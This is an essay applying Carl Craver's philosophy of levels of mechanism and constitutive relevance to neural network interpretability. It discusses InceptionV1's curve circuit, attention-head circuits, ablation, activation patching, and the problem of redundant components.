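# Craver's levels of mechanism and the interpretability of neural networks

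## What Craver means by a level of mechanism

Levels of mechanism are an idea from the philosophy of science about how the small parts of a system help explain what the whole system does. Carl Craver, a philosopher at Washington University in St. Louis, worked the idea out mainly for neuroscience. Neuroscientists think, for example, that a protein changing shape in the membrane of a brain cell helps explain how a rat finds its way through a maze it has run before. On Craver's account, it can help explain this because the protein is a working part of a larger working part, and so on for a few levels, up to the mechanism the rat remembers with. Some philosophers now apply the account to artificial neural networks, where there is a similar gap between the numbers inside a trained network and the behaviour people see. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to close that gap by explaining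 a network's behaviour through its internal parts and their interactions.

Craver's account rests on a definition of mechanism. Biologists explain a great deal with few laws, so their work fits badly with the older view that to explain an event is to derive it from laws of nature. No law describes how proteins bind to regions of DNA, for instance. In *Thinking About Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) proposed that biologists look instead for mechanisms, which are entities and activities organised so that they are "productive of regular changes" between a set-up condition and an end condition. When one neuron signals to another, the sending cell releases molecules of neurotransmitter, which drift across a narrow gap, bind to receptors on the receiving cell and change its voltage. The molecules and receptors are entities, and releasing, drifting and binding are activities. The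 organisation is the arrangement and timing that signalling depends on, such as the closeness of the two cells and the order of the steps.

Machamer and colleagues gave activities equal standing with entities because entities cause things only by acting. For example, pneumonia clears up because of what penicillin does. They confined the argument to molecular biology and neurobiology. They suspected that it would apply to other sciences, perhaps even to cognitive mechanisms, but left that open, so applying it to a neural network goes beyond what they argued.

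A looser definition is now widely used. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), it drops the word "regular", so that mechanisms that work once or irregularly also count, and requires only that the organised parts be responsible for the phenomenon. "Responsible" covers two cases. A mechanism can produce a phenomenon, as a process produces its end state. It can also make up the phenomenon, as the movements of a heart's chambers and valves make up its pumping, and this is the relation that Craver's levels concern.

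### The definition

Craver, in *Levels* (2015), lists many senses of "level", including levels of size, abstraction, processing and theory, and thinks that people switch between them without noticing. (David Marr's well-known levels, which are different ways of describing one system, are another kind.) To define any one sense, Craver asks what kind of item is sorted into levels, what puts one item above another, and what puts two items at the same level.

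In levels of mechanism, the items are things that systems and their parts do. A system S does something, ψ (psi), and one of its parts, X, does something, φ (phi). The phrase "S's ψ-ing" leaves the verb blank, so it can stand for the heart's pumping or the rat's remembering. *Levels* defines X's φ-ing, in the section *Parts and wholes*, as being below S's ψ-ing if and only if the φ-ing is a component in the ψ-ing. A component is a part, in space and time, that is also relevant to what the whole is doing.

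Whether a part counts as a component of a mechanism depends mainly on its relevance to the phenomenon being explained. *The requirements of mechanistic explanation* illustrates this with a car. The engine, the accelerator and the gas tank are components in the car's accelerating. The mud-flaps and the windshield wipers are not, though they are also parts of the car. If the phenomenon is instead keeping the windshield clear in the rain, the wipers are components and the accelerator is not.

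Craver's name for this relation is constitutive relevance, and in *Levels* he makes do with a rough version of it, borrowed from J. L. Mackie's work on causes. A component is not enough for the phenomenon by itself, but it belongs to some set of parts that are enough together, and the set would fall short without it. Other sets might do the job too. A spark plug can't move a car alone, a petrol engine can't move it without spark plugs, and electric cars manage with none. (Craver's 2007 test for relevance, mutual manipulability, is to change the part and watch the whole, then change the whole and watch the part.)

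X's φ-ing is itself something that a system does, so it can have components of its own, and those can have components in turn. Mechanisms nest in this way. To exclude irrelevant parts, each step down must admit only what is relevant to the phenomenon at the top. Craver's example is Eric, a pool player on a championship team. Eric's hair is part of Eric, but nobody would count it as part of the team, because it doesn't contribute to the victory. A muscle contraction is relevant because it contributes to Eric's shot, which contributes to the victory.

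### Running a maze, four levels down

Craver has used one example for years, and *Interlevel Experiments and Multilevel Mechanisms in the Neuroscience of Memory* (Craver 2002) covers it in the most detail. At the top level is the ψ-ing to be explained, a rat or mouse finding its way through a maze.

The hippocampus is one level down. Many neuroscientists think this region of the brain forms a map of the animal's surroundings. In the early 1970s John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky recorded from single cells in the hippocampus while rats moved about a maze. Certain cells each fired in bursts whenever the rat was in a particular spot and facing a particular way. The spots for different cells overlap slightly and together cover the space around the animal. Later researchers recorded from 70 to 150 such cells at once and could predict the rat's path from the recordings.

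The next level down, which is meant to explain how the hippocampus acquires its map, is the strengthening of synapses, the junctions between neurons. In long-term potentiation (LTP), a synapse changes so that a signal from the sending cell has a larger effect on the receiving cell than before. Donald Hebb suggested in 1949 that memories might form this way, when the cells on both sides of a synapse are active together.

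The bottom level consists of molecules, above all the NMDA receptor, a protein on the receiving cell. When the sending cell releases the neurotransmitter glutamate, the glutamate binds to the receptor, which changes shape and exposes a pore. If the receiving cell is quiet, magnesium ions block the pore. If the receiving cell is already active, the magnesium floats out and calcium flows in, setting off a chain of reactions. These reactions are thought to make other receptors more numerous or more sensitive, and later to alter the structure of the synapse. So the pore passes calcium only when both cells are active, which is the condition Hebb proposed, one level up, for strengthening a synapse. A fact about one ion can thus matter to a fact about memory through the levels in between.

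Machamer and colleagues think that explanations "bottom out" at the parts and activities that a field regards as unproblematic. Neurobiologists usually stop at molecules and seldom go on to the quantum physics of chemical bonds, although some problem might one day require it. Craver expected the number of levels, currently four, to change as research went on. These four also cover only one branch of the hierarchy, since the hippocampus is one of several components involved in the animal's navigation.

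### Local levels

In 1958 Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam divided nature into six layers: elementary particles, atoms, molecules, cells, organisms and societies. In their scheme, any cell is below any organism, wherever the two are. Craver instead ranks a component only relative to a mechanism it contributes to. A neuron in a rat's hippocampus is below that hippocampus if it contributes to what the hippocampus is doing. It is neither above nor below the rat's kidney, because neither is part of the other and the neuron does nothing for the kidney. The neuron need not even be below everything its own hippocampus does, since it might contribute to some of those activities and not to others. On Craver's definition, the cells that make up a working organ are below that organ, but to say that cells in general are at a lower level than organs would be to return to something like the 1958 layers.

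Researchers therefore have to identify a system's levels separately for each phenomenon, by finding out which parts are relevant to it. Two phenomena in the same brain may require quite different divisions into levels.

In Craver's account, being "at the same level" means almost nothing. Craver says only that two activities share a level if both are components in one mechanism and neither is a component in the other. A part can't be larger than its whole, which gives a rough ordering by size from top to bottom, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that things of radically different sizes can be at the same level. Craver accepts this, but Eronen's *No Levels, No Problems* (2013) counts it as a defect that conflicts with Craver's view of causation.

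Mechanisms also differ from heaps. The mass of a sand pile is roughly the sum of the masses of its grains, and swapping two grains of equal mass doesn't change it. Craver imagines rebuilding the cells of a hippocampus as a bust of the Dalai Lama. The mass would stay the same, but the capacity to process information would be lost, because it depends on how the cells connect and when they fire. Craver means only this kind of organisation when he calls a mechanism more than the sum of its parts. There is nothing mysterious about it. Two toothpicks stacked crosswise make a lever, though neither is a lever alone. The difference between mechanisms and heaps is one of degree, since brains also rely on many processes that are close to plain sums, such as the flow of ions across a cell membrane.

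### Why a whole does not cause its parts to act

Craver thinks that running a maze does not, strictly speaking, cause a rat's hippocampal cells to fire, and that the firing does not cause the rat to run well, though it is natural to say so. Craver and Bechtel (2007) give several reasons in *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, mainly that a cause and its effect have to be distinct events. They borrow the philosopher David Lewis's example that speaking a whole sentence does not cause the speaker to speak its first half. Running the maze likewise already includes the firing, so it cannot cause the firing. Causation also tends to run one way (a virus produces spots, but the spots do not produce the infection), whereas a whole and its parts change together, because altering a working part is altering the mechanism.

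Large and small things can still affect each other. Viruses infect elephants, and cocaine affects both cells and societies. The difficulty arises only when one thing is a component of the other. In such cases, Craver and Bechtel analyze apparent causation between levels as causation within a level combined with composition between levels. For example, light entering the eye causes the eye to convert light into nerve signals. This conversion is partly composed of a change in the shape of rhodopsin, a light-sensitive molecule in the retina. The shape change causes the electrical response of the cell containing the rhodopsin, but it does not cause the eye's conversion of light, because it is a stage of that conversion.

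Some of the trouble comes from ambiguous names for the phenomenon. "Long-term potentiation" can mean the whole process, from the first burst of stimulation to the strengthened synapse, or just the strengthened synapse. The opening of the NMDA receptor is a component of the process and a cause of the strengthened synapse. Both descriptions are correct as long as we keep the two meanings separate.

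Craver and Bechtel concede that their arguments are not decisive. Amin disagrees with them in *The Philosopher's Error*, arguing that downward causation is intelligible because a whole can have relations other than being made of its parts.

### All and only the relevant components

In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Craver says that a good mechanistic explanation describes "all and only" the entities, activities, properties and organisational features that are relevant to the phenomenon (quoted in Baumgartner and Casini, *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, 2025). An account of how a car accelerates can therefore go wrong by leaving out the gas tank or by including the mud-flaps.

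In *When mechanistic models explain*, Craver treats the complete description of a mechanism as an ideal, which practically nobody achieves. He admits that such a description would be too unwieldy for prediction and would enlighten no human reader. Working scientists leave out whatever does not matter for their purposes. How much they include depends on those purposes, but Craver regards what is relevant to a given phenomenon as an objective fact.

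A mechanism sketch is an incomplete explanation that describes some of a mechanism's parts and activities but leaves out others. The biochemist Paul Zamecnik's 1953 diagram of how cells make proteins included an energy source and an assembly site, but nothing that could put the amino acids in the right order. A gap like that does no harm if everyone can see it. Craver worries more about gaps hidden by words. "Encode", "process", "inhibit" and "represent" can all name an activity without specifying what it is, and anyone who forgets this has only "an illusion of understanding". "Channel" was such a word in the study of nerve cells for some years. At meetings of the Biophysical Society between 1965 and 1973, prominent scientists would ask any speaker who used it to first declare that it had no mechanistic implications. Biochemists later isolated the channel proteins, and the word came to refer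 to a known part.

Craver requires an explanation to describe how a mechanism actually works, so neither accurate predictions nor plausible guesses are enough to turn a sketch into an explanation. In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations that captured the form and speed of the nerve impulse. But they wrote that quite different equations could have described their data equally well, and that the success of theirs was no evidence for the mechanism they had in mind. In 1954, James Watson proposed that amino acids line up by fitting into holes along a molecule of RNA. His proposal supplied the ordering step missing from Zamecnik's diagram, but it was false. Craver calls this sort of conjecture a "how-possibly" model.

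### Terms for neural networks

Artificial neural networks have parts too. A neuron is a unit that multiplies each number it receives by a learned weight, adds the results, and passes the total through a simple function to get a single number, its activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, with earlier layers feeding later ones. A layer is not a level in Craver's sense, because an early layer supplies input to a later one but is not part of it. This is an inference from his definition. A feature is a pattern of activity, often spread over many neurons, that researchers take to represent something, such as a place name or the fact that a text is in French. A circuit is a subset of the network's connected parts that together carry out a function. To find out what a part does, researchers can remove or silence it (ablation), or copy its activity from one run of the network into another (activation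 patching), and see what changes. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite the first network's activations as combinations of a few features drawn from a large learned set. Researchers use it to look for features that no single neuron carries.

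## The case for treating a trained network as a nested mechanism

Before training a neural network, engineers choose its number of layers, how its neurons connect, and what score the training should improve, but not what each neuron ends up doing. An automatic procedure adjusts the weights, sometimes billions of them, and groups of neurons take on specialised roles that nobody planned. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) starts from this fact. Because nobody designed the trained network's working organisation, researchers have to discover it.

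Kästner and Crook think most research on explaining AI is poorly suited to that goal because it follows a strategy they call divide and conquer. Researchers build many separate tools, each designed to answer one kind of question for one kind of user. LIME, for instance, fits a simple model around a single decision to show which features of the input counted most. Other tools could identify a change that would have got a rejected loan application approved. Kästner and Crook accept that such tools do these jobs well. But they object that none of them shows how the network's internal structure turns inputs into outputs, so none is much help in predicting what the network will do with unfamiliar inputs. Collecting results from several tools doesn't fix this, since the results stay unconnected.

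Their example is CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. Researchers found that CLIP classified an apple as a phone when they stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability testing had not predicted this. A tool that highlights the influential part of the picture would correctly pick out the label, but it wouldn't explain why the label outweighed the apple. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that respond to both images and text, which makes the mistake easy to explain and anticipate. This is a good argument for looking inside a network, but a weaker one for nested levels, since the explanation uses one kind of neuron and no hierarchy.

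Kästner and Crook conclude that researchers should study a sufficiently complex network the way biologists study an organism. They recommend three activities that philosophers have described in the life sciences. Decomposition breaks a capacity down into simpler sub-functions, and often breaks those down again. Localisation assigns each sub-function to a part of the system. In recomposition, researchers build the system back up from what they have learned. Any structure that serves a function in the system can count as a part, even if it isn't a neuron or a layer. In the best case, the result is an account at several levels, which Kästner and Crook draw as circles containing smaller circles, citing Craver. They therefore apply Craver's hierarchy to networks, though they say little about what puts one thing at a lower level than another.

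Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, reaches much the same conclusion by applying Machamer and colleagues' definition of mechanism to a network. In an image classifier, the entities include neurons, filters and circuits, and the activities include the arithmetic they perform. The set-up condition is a network with its weights in place and an image to process, and the end condition is a probability for each category. Rabiza also sees a practical use for levels, because a developer looking for an error needs the fine detail, while most users would be better off with an overview.

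Millière and Buckner (2024) make this case for language models in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. They use Craver's account of neuroscience as their example of a search for multilevel mechanisms, and argue that researchers can intervene on a network's parts much as neuroscientists intervene on a brain's. They grant that evolved nervous systems and engineered networks differ in major ways. Their main objection is that saying a language model predicts the next word, or that it multiplies matrices, only redescribes its behaviour without explaining it. Even a complete formula for the model would be useless on its own for explaining why it behaves as it does in a specific context, because the formula doesn't pick out the parts that matter.

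These are good reasons to look for mechanisms in networks, but a network might not have nested mechanisms to find. Nobody designed its structure, so it could be a tangle.

### The curve circuit

Kästner and Crook, and also Rabiza, rely on the same worked example, a circuit in the 2014 image classifier InceptionV1. Engineers trained InceptionV1 to sort photographs into categories, and nothing in the training directly rewarded it for detecting curves. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh, Carter and colleagues (2020) nevertheless found ten neurons in its fifth layer that seemed to detect them. Each neuron responds most strongly to a curve at one orientation and less as the curve turns away from it, and together the ten cover most orientations.

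It is easy to misjudge what a neuron responds to, so much of the work went into ruling out other explanations for these ten. They might respond just as strongly to something other than curves, so the researchers generated images to make each neuron fire as strongly as possible. The images always contained curves, even when the researchers rewarded variety. The neurons might also detect objects that happen to contain curves, since many of the photographs that excited one neuron most were of clocks. The researchers traced which neurons in the previous layer had driven that response and found that it came from the curves in the pictures.

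The researchers also drew their own images, which contained only a curve. These drawings could raise a neuron's response to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average. Changing the colour of the curve, or filling it in, made little difference. Kästner and Crook rely heavily on this test because it rules out the idea that the neurons recognise a limited set of curved objects. The researchers then drew angles to test whether any shape at the right orientation would activate the neurons. The neurons responded only weakly to angles, mostly when one arm lined up with the preferred curve, and their response grew as the researchers rounded off the corner.

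"Detects curves" is a fair summary of what these neurons do, but some doubts remain. Cammarata labelled more than 800 photographs by hand, without seeing how one of the neurons had responded to them. By the team's preferred measure, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55 percent of that neuron's activity. The team attributed the rest to noise, labelling errors and curves too faint for a tired human to notice, and concluded that any second function must be rare. They also found that barely visible changes to a drawn curve could shift a response by several standard deviations, so an adversary could probably find exceptions to the summary.

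These tests concern what the neurons respond to. To learn how the neurons produce those responses, Cammarata, Goh, Carter and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, traced the connections back to the input. The circuit has around 50,000 parameters across five layers. Early neurons respond to edges at particular angles and feed neurons that respond to the rough beginnings of lines. Those feed neurons that respond to lines and simple curves, which in turn feed the ten curve neurons. Many of the neurons perform the same function at different rotations, so the researchers could describe the whole procedure in a few sentences. Kästner and Crook use this repetition to answer the worry that large networks are too complex to understand. If the same patterns keep recurring, researchers don't have to examine the 175 billion parameters of a model like GPT-3 one at a time.

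One of the researchers then recomposed the mechanism by setting a blank network's weights by hand, following the description. When the team showed both networks the same drawn curves in a range of sizes and orientations, the handmade neurons responded much as the trained ones did. Kästner and Crook consider this a severe test, meaning one that the hypothesis would very probably have failed if it were false.

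That seems a little strong, because the rebuild shows only that the described procedure can detect curves and that the description omits no step the job requires. InceptionV1 could still get the same responses in another way, a point Hodgkin and Huxley made about their equations for the nerve impulse. The evidence that InceptionV1 uses this procedure comes from its weights, which the researchers had traced. Together, the tracing and the rebuild make a good case, and a better one than biologists can usually get. But the handmade circuit did not cope with changes of colour and texture as the natural one does, so the short description leaves out some of what the natural circuit does.

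### Stages of processing and levels of mechanism

People who work on networks often call later layers "higher", and the sequence from edges to lines to curves can look like a hierarchy of levels. Rabiza gives a similar example of a multilevel hierarchy, in which filtering the input yields maps of simple features and repeated filtering then leads to a classification in the final layers.

Craver distinguishes levels of processing from levels of mechanism. In levels of processing, one item is upstream or downstream of another. Visual information passes from the retina to a relay station deep in the brain and on to the visual cortex, but the retina is not a part of the cortex. In levels of mechanism, the lower-level items are components of the whole, and a component is neither upstream nor downstream of its whole. Craver's examples are biological. If we apply his distinction to InceptionV1, a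 neuron that responds to lines is upstream of the curve neuron it feeds but is not a component of it. The fifth layer is therefore not at a higher level of mechanism than the second. Both layers are parts of the network, and if both are relevant to what the network is doing, they are at the same level, one below the network as a whole.

The confusion is understandable because the things that neurons detect are often related as part to whole, even though the neurons themselves are not. For example, a short line is part of a curve, and neurons in later layers respond to larger patches of the image.

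The curve example does contain levels in Craver's sense, but they don't follow the order of the network's layers. The table sorts the main relations by inference from Craver's definitions. Neither Kästner and Crook nor Rabiza set out this sorting.

| One activity | Another activity | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Edge neurons firing | Line neurons firing | Earlier to later |
| Line neurons firing | Curve neurons firing | Earlier to later |
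| A neuron multiplying one input by its weight | That neuron responding to a line | Part to whole |
| One curve neuron responding to one orientation | The group of ten covering most orientations | Part to whole |
| Line neurons firing | The circuit detecting a curve | Part to whole |
| The circuit detecting a curve | InceptionV1 classifying a photograph | Part to whole, if the circuit is relevant to that classification |

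The last row holds only if InceptionV1 uses the curve circuit's output to classify images. The tests on the curve neurons show that the circuit detects curves, but not that the network uses the result to identify, say, a bicycle in a photograph. And since Craver's levels are local, the circuit might be a component in classifying bicycles but not in classifying something with no curves in it.

The table lists the line neurons' firing both as a cause of the curve neurons' firing and as a part of the circuit's detecting a curve. "Curve detection" has the same double meaning that Craver and Bechtel found in "long-term potentiation". If it means the whole process from the image to the final response, the line neurons' firing is a component of it. If it means only the response of the ten curve neurons, the line neurons' firing is one of its causes. Either usage is fine, as long as it stays the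 same throughout an explanation.

Language models show the same pattern. Millière and Buckner describe a circuit that lets a model continue a sequence from earlier in its text. Suppose the text reads "the cat sat on the mat. The cat". The circuit uses two attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text. At "sat", a head in the first layer stores that the preceding word was "cat". At the second "cat", a head in the next layer matches the current word to that stored information and makes "sat" a more likely next word. Millière and Buckner say such research aims at a hierarchy of features and circuits. In Craver's terms, both heads are components of the circuit that continues the sequence, so both are one level below it, even though the second head is in a later layer.

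We therefore can't infer how many levels of mechanism a network has from how many layers it has. GPT-3 has 96 layers, but it need not have more levels than a two-layer network.

### Whether networks come apart

A mechanism needs parts with different roles, and networks may not have them. Millière and Buckner explain that a single neuron often belongs to several unrelated features, so disabling it disturbs several functions at once. This is a serious problem for anyone using Craver's account. Craver points out that cutting his dog, Spike, into four sections of about equal length would produce parts of a sort, but biologists look for parts that work more or less independently. If every neuron's behaviour depended heavily on nearly all the others, a network could be divided only into arbitrary sections like these.

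Kästner and Crook reply that a component can be a pattern spread over many neurons, so nobody should expect functions to match single neurons or layers. Researchers use methods such as sparse autoencoders to look for components of this kind. Kästner and Crook add that some systems are easier to decompose than others, and that researchers can learn how easy a given network is to decompose only by trying. Better methods also keep extending the range of systems that researchers can usefully decompose.

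The curve circuit is a counterexample to the claim that networks can't be decomposed at all, but it is much weaker evidence that networks in general are nested mechanisms. It covers roughly one percent of InceptionV1, which has 22 layers and between five and six million parameters, and it sits near the input, where the jobs are simplest. The researchers chose curves partly because they are easy to draw and are detected only a few layers deep. One layer further on, a neuron that looked like a curve detector with some odd extra responses turned out to respond to the rims of cups and pans seen at an angle. The team called the choice between "shape" and "object" at that depth a judgement call. They expected the ten neurons to take a week but spent months on them, though they say they understood the basics at first glance.

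Kästner and Crook want an account of how a whole system works, and an account of one percent of an old classifier falls far short of that. Rabiza concedes more than they do, writing that large networks may resemble systems that do not decompose and that success with small models does not guarantee success with big ones. Mechanistic explanations might cover only small, local subsystems. Where decomposition fails, Rabiza suggests explanations that draw on the overall pattern of connections and don't require separate parts.

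The reply also has a weakness. If any pattern of activity can count as a component, researchers who fail to find components can always blame their methods. Kästner and Crook say the exact conditions a system must meet are too complex a topic for their paper. That is reasonable in one article, but until someone specifies those conditions, it is hard to say what result would count against the claim that a network is decomposable enough.

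### Whether a network described in mathematics is a mechanism

The other objection concerns what a network is made of. Craver expects a full mechanistic explanation to include everything relevant, including the physical details, but descriptions of networks are mathematical and usually omit the computer that runs them. Ordinary hardware doesn't even have a physical object for each neuron, because it simulates the neurons by multiplying large arrays of numbers. A strict follower of Craver might therefore say that a network is not a genuine mechanism.

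Rabiza replies first that an explanation of a network is a mechanism sketch. In 2011 Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver argued that describing a system by its functions gives such a sketch, with the structural details left out. The functions still constrain the hardware, since a machine can run the network only if it has states that vary in the right ways. Rabiza's second reply is that a network is a functional mechanism, meaning that its organised parts are defined by what they do and could be made of anything. Rabiza borrows Piccinini's example of a Turing machine, an imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Nobody needs to build one to explain its computations by its parts and their organisation.

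The sketch reply works well for most of what researchers want to explain, but it may concede too much by treating the missing hardware as a gap. CLIP would presumably classify the labelled apple as a phone on any chip that did the same arithmetic. If the choice of chip makes no difference to that behaviour, then by Craver's standard of relevance the chip doesn't belong in the explanation. Rabiza mentions exceptions, such as running a large language model on a smartphone. In that case, the behaviour to be explained may be a slow answer or a failure to answer, and the hardware is relevant.

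It is doubtful that hardware would fill in the next level down, as molecules do beneath synapses, although calling the explanation a sketch also suggests that it would. Craver holds that hardware realises the algorithm it runs, so the two are different descriptions of the same whole. The algorithm is not located inside the computation as a receptor is inside a synapse. An ordinary chip may use the same transistors for one neuron's numbers and then for another's, so the line neuron need not correspond to any fixed part of the chip.

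The functional reply avoids this problem by no longer requiring physical parts, which stretches Craver's idea of a component. The Turing machine is also only a partial precedent, because its definition includes a tape with squares in a row and a device that moves along them, while the definition of a network mostly specifies which neurons feed into which others. Rabiza leaves the final status of networks open and argues that decomposition and localisation are useful either way. They may be, but their usefulness doesn't settle what kind of thing a network is.

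Craver's wording allows a simpler answer, which Rabiza does not use. A component has to lie within the whole in space or in time, and time may be enough. When a computer runs InceptionV1 on a photograph, it calculates the activity of the line neurons during the longer process of detecting a curve, which happens during the still longer process of classifying the picture. Each calculation is a physical event within a larger one, wherever on the chip it happens. On this reading, a running network can have nested mechanisms in Craver's sense, whereas a file of weights that isn't running does nothing and so has no ψ-ing to explain.

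## What evidence shows that a part belongs to the mechanism

Even if a running network contains nested mechanisms, much of what happens inside it may be irrelevant to the behaviour researchers want to explain. Craver's 2007 test for relevant parts, mutual manipulability, comes from experiments neuroscientists already do. The φ-ing of X, a part of S, is relevant to S's ψ-ing if some ideal intervention on the φ-ing changes the ψ-ing and some ideal intervention on the ψ-ing changes the φ-ing.

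The roundworm *C. elegans* backs up when something touches its head, and a neuron called ALML helps it do so. In a bottom-up experiment, researchers silence ALML and see whether the worm still backs up when touched, or stimulate ALML and see whether the worm backs up without being touched. In a top-down experiment, they tap the worm's head and record from ALML while the worm backs up.

Each half of the test excludes things that the other half would wrongly count as part of the mechanism. Blood flow in the brain rises when a person does a mental task, so it passes the top-down half. But preventing the rise doesn't stop the person from doing the task, so Craver concludes that the rise is not part of the mechanism. Nobody can complete a word without a beating heart, so the heartbeat passes the bottom-up half, but Craver treats it as a background condition.

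The conclusion is less clear when a part passes only one half of the test. In *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (2021), Craver, Glennan and Povich wrote that such a part's status is indeterminate. That would make the status of blood flow indeterminate too, but Baumgartner and Casini point out that Craver's 2007 book rules it out. They think Craver needs the stricter reading, because a test that never excludes anything can't show that an explanation describes "all and only" the relevant parts.

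Experiments on neural networks also fit the two halves of Craver's test, though this is an inference from his definitions. Ablation and steering are both bottom-up experiments. Ablation suppresses a part, while steering stimulates one by adding a chosen pattern to the network's activations during a run. Activation patching is also bottom-up and can either suppress or stimulate a part. Varying the task while recording activations is top-down, as were most of the tests on InceptionV1's curve neurons.

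Another common method gives only top-down evidence. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to read some fact off a network's activations. The probe can succeed even if the network doesn't use that fact. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might work out the word from the ripples, even though the pond doesn't use it.

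### The objection to top-down interventions

Craver borrowed the idea of an ideal intervention from the philosopher James Woodward. An ideal intervention to test whether one thing affects another must change the first and be able to affect the second only through that change. A sleeping pill that also lifts people's mood directly would be a bad way to test whether sleep improves mood.

Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter argued in 2016 that the top-down half of Craver's test can never meet this standard. A worm can't back up differently unless some of its parts behave differently, so anything that changes the backing up also changes some of those parts, and not by way of the backing up. Likewise, nobody can change how a network computes an answer without changing some of its activations. Philosophers call such interventions "fat-handed" (Kistler 2025, *Constitution and Causation in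 Mechanisms*). In 2015 Woodward proposed a looser definition of intervention that permits them, but Kistler reports that it remains controversial, partly because it seems to attribute to wholes effects that belong to their parts.

Researchers can tap worms and record from their neurons. The dispute is about what the recordings show if the tap is not a clean intervention on the whole.

### The 2021 repair

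Craver and colleagues reply that the tap acts on the start of a process. They redescribe the phenomenon as running from an input (the tap) to an output (the backward movement), with the parts' activities in between. Their revised test, matched interlevel experiments, has four conditions, which together are enough to show that a part is a component:

1. With the input present, suppressing the part changes or prevents the output.
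2. Stimulating the part brings about the output.
3. When the input leads to the output, the part is active.
4. The part's activity is of the same kind, and in an overlapping range, in all these experiments.

No experiment on this list acts on a whole to change one of its parts, so the objection no longer applies. Craver and colleagues add that to be a component is just to be causally between the input and the output.

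They include the fourth condition because the first three can be met for unrelated reasons. For example, brushing a worm's head with a hair makes the neuron ALML fire faster, and making ALML fire much faster can kill it, but brushing the worm with a hair cannot kill the neuron.

The revised test suits neural networks, which run from an input to an output anyway, but researchers may often break the fourth condition. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that several common interventions push activations outside the range that the network produces by itself. For example, suppose that the natural activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius r around zero. One input gives the activations (r, 0) and another gives (0, r), both on the edge of the disc. Copying the first neuron's value from the first run into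 the second gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and so outside the disc.

This does no harm if the difference doesn't affect later layers. But unnatural activity can switch on pathways that the network does not use on ordinary inputs, and the output may then change as a false hypothesis predicts. By inference, such a patch would satisfy the second condition but fail the fourth.

Craver and colleagues do not claim that every component will pass the test. They count a bicycle's bottom bracket, which holds the pedals' spindle in place, as a component, but a top-down experiment can't detect it because pedalling doesn't change it. By inference, such an experiment can't detect a trained network's weights either, because they stay the same whatever the input, though it can detect a neuron multiplying an input by a weight.

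### Whether components are just mediators

Şerban (2026), in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, accepts that the repair removes the incoherence but argues that it gives up too much. Şerban thinks the repair reduces constitution to causal mediation, replacing wholes and parts with a sequence of causes. In causal mediation, one thing affects another through a third, as the tap affects the worm's movement through ALML. Craver and colleagues come close to agreeing when they write that constitutive relevance "amounts to a kind of causal mediation", and they welcome the link with statistical work on mediation. Kistler objects that a chain of causes has no levels, so the repair loses the multilevel mechanisms that Craver set out to describe.

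Baumgartner and Casini make a similar complaint and also doubt that the four conditions are enough. Their counterexample is abstract, but a simplified version can be imagined for a network. In English texts, the answer depends on a certain head, but the head's activity doesn't depend on the cue that researchers are studying. In French texts, the cue activates the head, but the answer depends on another route instead. Researchers who do the bottom-up experiments in English and the top-down one in French could find that the head meets all four conditions, even though the cue doesn't affect the answer through the head in either language. Baumgartner and Casini propose keeping the background fixed, blocking the other route and checking whether the input still makes a difference. For interpretability, that means testing the whole path on the same prompts.

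They prefer a definition that builds on the original objection. If nobody can change a whole's behaviour without changing some of its parts, perhaps that link is what makes those parts components. On their No De-Coupling theory, a component belongs to a smallest set of parts such that anything that changes the whole's behaviour also changes something in the set, however many new causes researchers try. This keeps constitution separate from causation, and it can rule parts out, such as the bicycle's bottom bracket. Verdicts are always provisional, because an untried cause might change the whole's behaviour without changing anything in the set.

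The definition may exclude too much when applied to a network, though this is again an inference. If the behaviour is just the final answer, nothing can change it without changing the last layer's activations. Those activations alone then form such a set, so the definition excludes the earlier layers. Researchers could instead define the behaviour as the whole run from prompt to answer, but they would then have to decide which changes to a run count as changes to the behaviour.

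Şerban's charge matters less for interpretability than for Craver. According to *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026), activation patching came into language-model research from causal mediation analysis. People who use it already ask which parts carry an input's effect to the output. If components are just mediators, patching tests for them fairly directly.

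Patching alone can't establish levels. Kistler thinks that experiments reveal only causal relations, and that researchers must work out the part-whole relations from what they know about where and when each activity happens. That seems right for networks, and working out these relations seems easier there than in brains, since anyone with the weights can check which calculations make up a head's activity.

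### Two heads that do the same job

None of these tests handles spare parts well. Suppose a network produces some behaviour whenever an internal score reaches 1, and two attention heads, A and B, each add 1 to the score.

| Heads removed | Score | Behaviour occurs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | Yes |
| A only | 1 | Yes |
| B only | 1 | Yes |
| A and B | 0 | No |

Researchers who ablate one head at a time will see no effect and may conclude that neither head matters. This is wrong, because nothing else adds to the score. Mutual manipulability doesn't support their conclusion, because both heads are active during the behaviour and so pass the top-down half, but it doesn't show that the heads are components either. Craver and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with kidneys. Either kidney alone can regulate the concentration of the blood, so removing one may have no detectable effect, though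 both are components.

Craver's 2015 condition correctly counts both heads as components. With B left out, head A and the rest of the network are enough to produce the behaviour, but the rest of the network isn't enough without A. The same reasoning applies to B. Single ablation instead tests the larger set containing both heads, which is still enough when either one is removed alone.

The condition also suggests a better experiment, which is to remove B and then test A. But researchers seldom know in advance which parts can replace each other, and 20 heads have more than a million possible combinations. The problem is probably common, since Millière and Buckner cite several studies in which researchers switched off many of a language model's heads with little effect on important kinds of performance. Some of those heads may do nothing useful and others may be duplicates, and removing them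 one at a time won't show which are which.

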